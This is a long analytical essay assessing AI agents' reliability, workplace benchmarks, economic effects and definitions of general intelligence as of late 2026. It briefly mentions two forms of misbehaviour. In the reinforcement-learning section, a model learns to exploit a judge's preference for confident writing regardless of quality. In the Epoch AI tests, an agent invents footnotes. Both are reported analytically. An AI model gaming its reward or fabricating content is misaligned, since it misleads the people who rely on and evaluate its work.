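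Raising reliability on a task of fixed length also requires a large cut in mistakes. An agent that finishes a 100-step task half the time makes a fatal mistake at about 0.7% of steps. To finish 95% of the time, it must make about 13 times fewer mistakes, and to finish 99% of the time, about 69 times fewer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% a low bar and pointed out that there were no data on the length of tasks AI can complete with 95% or 99% reliability.

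Random slips explain only part of the failures, though. If they caused every failure, a model's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth. Some tasks, including some short ones, are beyond a model's ability, and more careful checking would not help with those.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The most detailed figures on agents at work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

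Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, but someone who knew only that agents succeed "about half the time" would badly misjudge how well they do at either.

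A modest rise in the success rate can make the difference between wasting a researcher's time and saving it. Suppose that a failed attempt is worthless and that the researcher can always recognize one. Then

time saved = chance of success × task length − time spent instructing and checking

Suppose a researcher would need three hours to do a task, or 45 minutes to instruct an AI and check its work. At March's success rate of 23%, handing the task over loses about four minutes on average. At October's 46%, it saves about 38 minutes. If the 25% rate for inference code applied to a task like this, the researcher would break even. This calculation leaves out mistakes the researcher misses, which make the balance worse, and usable pieces of failed attempts, which improve it.

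Researchers also step in when an attempt is going wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that in OpenAI's earlier figures, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November success rates leave out such assisted successes, so they understate how much the agents contribute. They may also overstate how much the models improved between March and October, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

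OpenAI's staff think the agents are worth having. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as before. The Rundown AI also reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents. In interviews, researchers still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

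Checking agents' work takes up some of the time they save, even in mathematics and even when the error rate is low. The day after OpenAI released its 372 AI-generated papers in October, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

### Naam's comparison

At 80% reliability, the horizons that Naam inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those for the same models at work inside OpenAI. Using Google's published documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, Naam found that the ratio for work at Google was 41. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

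Naam also estimated that the best models' benchmark horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, with typical task lengths of three and six hours, gives a similar answer.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
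|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, from the fitted curve | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon, from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% horizon in the bottom row supports Naam's further point that horizons inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, but the 50% horizon in the row above does not. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. It is also more trustworthy than the 80% horizon, because it is close to the task lengths that OpenAI reported on, while the 80% horizon depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

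Critics have raised three main objections to Naam's argument. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. Replacing Naam's inferred horizons with the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May would cut the gap with OpenAI from 33-fold to about 15-fold, although Mythos is a different company's model. Naam argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks. If that is right, a better index would have much of the same problem.

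Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little data on Anthropic, because the company redacted key evidence from METR's report and has not published comparable figures. Naam called this irresponsible and urged Anthropic to match OpenAI's openness. The public evidence doesn't suggest a large lead. In October, Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, and an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model tied for first. Anthropic could still have a much better model in-house.

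The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible, perhaps because the agent lacked a password or the researcher's idea could not work. If a quarter of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the fitted 80% horizon for the rest would rise from 17 minutes to about an hour, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about ninefold. But an employee who gets an impossible request can say so and suggest something else, so an agent that fails to do this still has a weakness.

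The two sets of horizons are probably also based on different kinds of workers. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's figures seem to refer to its own researchers, who know the code. In its original study of time horizons, METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might therefore take a newcomer about one to three and a half hours, which could account for much of the gap.

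Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a list of jobs that AI can take over. Employers pay people who know the work, so they care about how long a task takes those people. But the factor of 33 does not mean that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities by that much, and OpenAI's data do not show that progress on real tasks is slow.

### Experiments with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known randomized trial of AI at work. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, usually the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

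The result applies to experts working on code they knew unusually well, with tools that are now well out of date. Its more lasting lesson is that workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them, including estimates from inside AI companies, need checking against other evidence, because the developers could be wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more developers. In the raw data, developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded in February that recent models sped developers up materially, and probably by more than the data suggested. Some developers had refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves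 the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 15%, but the trial would find no saving if the developer withheld those three.

Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR judged the method unreliable and began looking for others, so there is no trustworthy controlled estimate of how much the coding agents of late 2026 speed up experienced programmers.

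Individual projects show what is possible in favorable conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

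These are large pieces of commercially useful work that no AI system could have done in 2024. They also suit agents very well. In a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide which features customers want, and an agent can compare the two programs and correct itself.

AI has been tested in the field on customer support, an easier kind of work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and agents decided whether to use them. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained about twice as much, and the best gained little. The model was based on GPT-3, so it did not need to be very capable to be useful under human supervision.

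### Tests on whole assignments

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to ordinary office work than most benchmarks. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

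Results from the Remote Labor Index look very different. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which had taken about 29 hours on average. Reviewers asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects. That figure predates the agents that impressed programmers a month or two later, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported in June that agents still rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark.

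The results of both tests can be right, because the tests set different tasks and apply different standards. GDPval gives the model its materials and asks for one document or file, while the freelance projects are longer and often combine drawings, video and other formats. GDPval's judges only choose the better of two pieces of work, so an AI can win even if both have faults, but a client who pays for a finished building plan can't use one that is 90% right.

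Epoch AI has tried to avoid both problems by testing models on its own work. In February 2026 Ho gave AI agents three tasks from the job, and they failed all of them:

- Rebuild a web page for exploring an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code made a working page, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- Write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Claude's draft had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
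- Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text to one of them but invented the footnotes.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues scored the results by the standards they apply to coworkers. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points. Epoch AI concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs. Hong reached the same conclusion after a November test that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

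A score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of Epoch AI's work. If the requirements that each article fails to meet include factual accuracy, someone still has to check everything. But these tests measure what AI can do without help, and a draft that meets most of the requirements may save a person hours. The models that scored highest in October were also at or near the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which suggests that benchmarks are a fair guide to which models are better at work. However, benchmark scores don't reliably show whether any model is good enough to do the work.

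| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, March 2026 | Experts like the AI's work at least as much as a professional's | 83% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | A client would accept the finished project | 2.5% |
| UC Berkeley's benchmark, July 2026 | The agent completes a real work task | About 25% |
| OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | The agent finishes a 2–4 hour task unaided | 46% |
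| Epoch AI's own work, October 2026 | Share of the points on a staff-standard marking scheme | 65% |

The Berkeley figure comes from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Averaging these numbers would be misleading because the tasks and standards have so little in common. Results are even lower on work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations in November, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

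### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Customers are paying far more for AI than they did a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic are together on course for more than $200 billion in annual revenue, though Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's growth rate was stagnating. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than any benchmark score, because businesses that get nothing from a product eventually stop paying for it. But it is an imperfect measure, because some customers are experimenting, some buy AI for entertainment, and investors' money lets the companies charge less than they otherwise might.

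Even $200 billion is only about 0.2% of the world's economic output, so we should not expect it to stand out in national statistics. A rough rule for the effect on productivity, or output per hour worked, is

productivity gain ≈ share of work done with AI × share of time saved on that work

If AI cut the time people spent on the 5.7% of work tasks they used it for at the end of 2025 by 30%, productivity would be about 1.7% higher than without AI. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.6% a year. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. It was negative in 2022 and above 2% in 2024. One strong or poor year is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is transforming the economy or is useless.

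Employment studies can look more closely at the most affected workers, and they have reached different conclusions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study accounted for shocks that hit whole companies, but other causes are hard to rule out, such as the end of technology companies' pandemic hiring boom.

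For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, but the study found no detectable effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies are compatible if employers have hired fewer beginners while the pay and hours of existing staff have barely changed.

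Both studies mainly describe the effects of chatbots, because their data end before coding agents became reliable. Todd's review still found no large effect by autumn 2026, and Hong and colleagues wrote in October that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

### Slow adoption or lack of ability

A weak economic effect could mean that AI cannot do the work, or that it can but people have not yet arranged to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize slow adoption. If ability is the obstacle, a better model could change things within months, but if adoption is the obstacle, the effects of today's models will keep growing for years even if models stop improving.

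Few workers face lower barriers to using AI than OpenAI's researchers, who have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. Udinmwen reported that some run up AI bills of $23,000 a day. Their agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they get, so slow adoption is not the main reason for those failures. Epoch AI's staff are also enthusiastic users, and the models still fell short of their standards.

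Many programmers adopted coding agents within months of the improvement in late 2025. This suggests that individual programmers had held off because the agents weren't capable enough, since they can try a new tool in an afternoon without asking anyone. A hospital or a bank has to consider privacy, liability and staff training first, so other fields will probably follow more slowly.

AI also improves more slowly in other fields because companies have commercial reasons to concentrate on code. Epoch AI estimated that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Total pay for software engineers is therefore roughly nine times that for writers.

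Some of the delay comes from the structure of jobs. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up that half further can never make the whole job twice as fast. Meetings, approvals and waiting for other people soon take up most of the time, and a better model does little to shorten them unless the employer reorganizes the work.

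Ho expected something similar in his own job. He gave AI about even odds of being able to do each of his three tasks by early 2029 at the latest, but he did not expect it to replace him by then. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

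## Would continued gains amount to general intelligence?

A model could learn to write excellent podcast questions and still not know what to ask after a surprising answer. People who accept the generality claim expect more progress of the same kind to close such gaps and eventually produce general intelligence. Whether they are right depends on what counts as general intelligence and on whether models trained mostly on checkable tasks also improve at work that nobody can check quickly.

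### Three definitions and the models of December 2026

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They compare a system with people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An Emerging AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging and thought no system had yet reached Competent.

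OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most paid work. Demis Hassabis set a higher bar at Davos in January 2026. Kahn reported that he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

| Definition | Do the best models of December 2026 meet it? |
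|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Yes, and models have done so since 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Arguably on short, well-specified tasks, but not on long projects |
| OpenAI's charter | No |
| Hassabis | No |

The Competent level is the hardest to judge. GPT-5.4 matched or beat experienced professionals in 83% of GDPval's comparisons, but in November Epoch AI found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff. OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy, which is easier to judge. In October, agents working at OpenAI finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so they did not meet that requirement.

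Continued gains could meet one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without ever meeting another. A system that did most paid work cheaply but never produced an original scientific idea would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Hassabis's definition.

### Why reinforcement learning favors checkable work

Reinforcement learning works only as well as its scoring does. A program that runs tests on code is quick, cheap and usually right. For a research proposal, the score has to come from a person or another model, and either may be wrong. If a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability *q*, then roughly

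comparisons needed, relative to a perfect judge = 1 / (2*q* − 1)^2

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that gives an idea of how reliable expert judges are. Researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. A judge who was right that often would need about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge, and one who was right 60% of the time would need 25 times as many.

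More comparisons can average out random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge tends to prefer confident writing, the model learns to write confidently, whether or not its ideas are good. Slow feedback is also a serious obstacle. It might take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. In that time, a program that takes ten minutes to score an attempt can score more than 50,000 of them, one after another.

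Companies do try to improve their models' judgment. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.7 "more tasteful and creative" on professional tasks, and a spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* (2026) that this meant work closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. But training one kind of judgment may not improve other kinds much. In a comment on *TASTE*, a forum post about the benchmark, one of the benchmark's creators wrote that models would probably be much stronger by now if such improvements carried over easily.

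### METR's judgment tasks

For the November 20 update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff assessed. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts differ on the first result. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal reported that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a milder verdict because an evaluation METR would not run could still contain a helpful idea. Both accounts add that Claude Opus 5.5 reached METR's "borderline above the bar" rating, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Clearing METR's bar apparently did not make an evaluation usable, and reporting only that none was useful leaves out considerable improvement.

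The speed of that improvement is hard to determine. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Kapoor, who expects AI's effects to spread slowly, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

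Two other tests found similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared research ideas from AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This suggests that their weakness may be narrower than "judgment" in general. Models can learn to avoid recognized faults in study design, such as comparing two groups that differed from the start, but nobody has a comparable list of what makes a question worth asking.

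### Choosing experiments

The best evidence that AI can exercise some research judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). They built eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

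They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to choose experiments. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best human attempt:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

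Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, because it set the model's average run against the best of at least two people. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

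Recent models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results has not seen a matching acceleration. That quality, measured by how far each model's final score rose above a weak starting solution relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

In one side experiment directly relevant to vague tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function for four of the eight tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed.

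| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the scores reduced both models' efficiency by about half or slightly more, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts always had the scores, so the hidden-score figures understate how the models would do in a fair comparison. The newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with visible scores and about nine times as efficient with hidden ones. If progress carried over only to tasks with visible scores, its advantage should have been much smaller when the scores were hidden. This is the most direct evidence here that gains on checkable tasks extend to vaguer ones, but these tasks still had a correct measure of success for the models to guess.

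TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. The models also did not come up with new kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this result does not show a difference between AI and people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for real invention, or the tasks may not have required it.

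The models were worse than the strongest humans at telling real improvements from chance. Those humans first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic compared the next steps its models proposed in real research sessions with those of the human researchers. Claude Mythos's proposals beat the researchers' in 60% of cases, up from 50% for Opus 4.7. This result deserves less weight than TasteVal's because Anthropic was testing its own models, while experiments determined TasteVal's scores.

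### How much mathematics tells us

In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. A program that checks proofs helps in training, and it helps again when a company uses the finished model, because the company can buy success with sheer quantity. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

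If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include one, and the proof checker would find it. If all of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they did about a century of nonstop work combined.

Making many attempts helps far less without a reliable checker. Suppose 10,000 attempts produce business strategies instead, and again 1 in 1,000 is good. If a judge approves every good strategy and 1% of the bad ones, about 10 good strategies and 100 bad ones get through, so an approved strategy has only a 9% chance of being good. A company could not test 110 strategies as easily as a computer checks 110 proofs.

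The proofs are still evidence that the agents do more than guess repeatedly. A proof checker can confirm that an intermediate step is correct, but not that it helps complete the proof. In a long proof, the agents have to pick the few useful steps from many correct ones, often long before they learn whether their plan works. Mathematics therefore requires judgment, even though the final result is easy to check.

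These mathematical results are much weaker evidence that AI can choose its own problems. People had posed the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems long before AI worked on them. Before either result, Hassabis said at Davos that AI would have to produce its own breakthrough conjectures to match human intelligence, which he called "much harder" than proving existing ones. Under his definition, a machine that proved every famous open conjecture but couldn't suggest important new ones would not be AGI. The dispute over who had the central idea for Navier–Stokes makes that result still weaker evidence of originality.

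### Abilities said to be missing

According to Kahn, Hassabis named several abilities that current systems lacked, including learning from a few examples, learning continually and better long-term memory.

Continual learning means keeping what one learns while working. A person who makes a mistake on Monday may handle the same problem better on Friday, and after a year may work quite differently. A language model's connections normally stay fixed once its developer finishes training it. Within a session it can use anything in the text it has read, and an agent can save notes to read later. Notes are good for facts but are a poor substitute for practice, just as reading about the violin is not enough to learn to play it.

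In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that gets zero for this ability cannot score above 90% overall, however good it becomes at mathematics. In July 2026, Epoch AI's board-game test gave early signs that models still had trouble learning from experience. But many of the big successes of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes proof, came from systems with this weakness. How much the weakness limits AI in a given job depends on how much of the job relies on knowledge that nobody has written down.

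LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model, and so cannot reliably predict the results of actions, is harder to test. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large. By 2023 OpenAI's language models could answer the question correctly. This refutes the example, with the small reservation that the models may have been trained on LeCun's own explanation, which was public by then. It doesn't show that the same models could plan a robot's movements around a crowded kitchen.

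In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured prediction directly, though in a narrow field, by asking models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would cover 90% of that distance by October 2030. So models can predict the results of some of their actions, but they are improving at this much more slowly than at choosing experiments.

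Agents that write code often need little foresight, because they can run a program and see what happens. A robot can't test whether a glass will break without risking breaking it. If LeCun is right about what AI systems lack, the gap should therefore matter most in physical work and in decisions that are hard to reverse.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Of Marcus's doubts, the ARC-AGI tests come closest to checking the main one, that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that has practiced a skill millions of times may show very little intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind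 the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy.

| Test | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | GPT-3: 0%. GPT-4o: 5% | OpenAI's o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Single digits for reasoning models | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% for the leading models | Not comparable with the earlier tests |

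Language models took about five years to do well on the first test and less than one to do well on the second. At first, part of the gain required far more computing power. The run in which o3 scored 87.5% used 172 times as much as a run that scored 75.7%. o3 had also trained on some of the public puzzles, which the rules allow, so the later scores measure learning from practice as well as learning on the spot. But the hidden puzzles were new, and a system that had only memorized old answers would have failed them.

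In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the controls, rules and goal of a simple game without being told them. People can finish every game. The scoring is strict because it squares the ratio of the number of actions a person needs to the number the model needs. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model earns only 1% for that level. A score below 1% therefore means that the models explored far less efficiently than people, not necessarily that they finished almost nothing.

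The March scores come from models much older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to about 85% in 11 months, so the March results are weak evidence about December's models. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He could still devise such tasks in March 2026, though he had to switch from still pictures to interactive games.

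### How claims about missing abilities have fared

Critics have often been wrong when they said AI would never do a specific thing. LeCun's table example held up for about a year. Claims that present models lack an ability have a better record, but they go out of date quickly. The post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tested how well models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, judged research papers. Its conclusion was right for the models of that time. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 was beating the best human attempts at choosing experiments, though that is a different skill from judging papers.

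Broader claims about what AI cannot do last longer, partly because nobody can say what would disprove them. Axios reported that some AI optimists and some critics consider taste a human trait that no one can teach a machine. TasteVal is good evidence against this view if taste includes choosing experiments. But if taste means knowing which problems matter, the results from Hall and Myers and from METR have not disproved the view so far.

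This record is also biased toward failed predictions. People remember a confident claim that AI would never do something it did within a year, but they seldom revisit a modest prediction that came true. Critics who said in 2022 that fluent models would keep inventing facts were right for years, and household robots are still rare.

The record makes it reasonable to expect progress on any weakness that can be tested with a clear score, because developers can then train models to improve on it. Continual learning may be such a weakness, since a test can show whether a model plays its hundredth game better than its first. Choosing important problems is harder to score, because it may take a decade to see whether a question was a good one, and by then thousands of other people's decisions will have affected the result.
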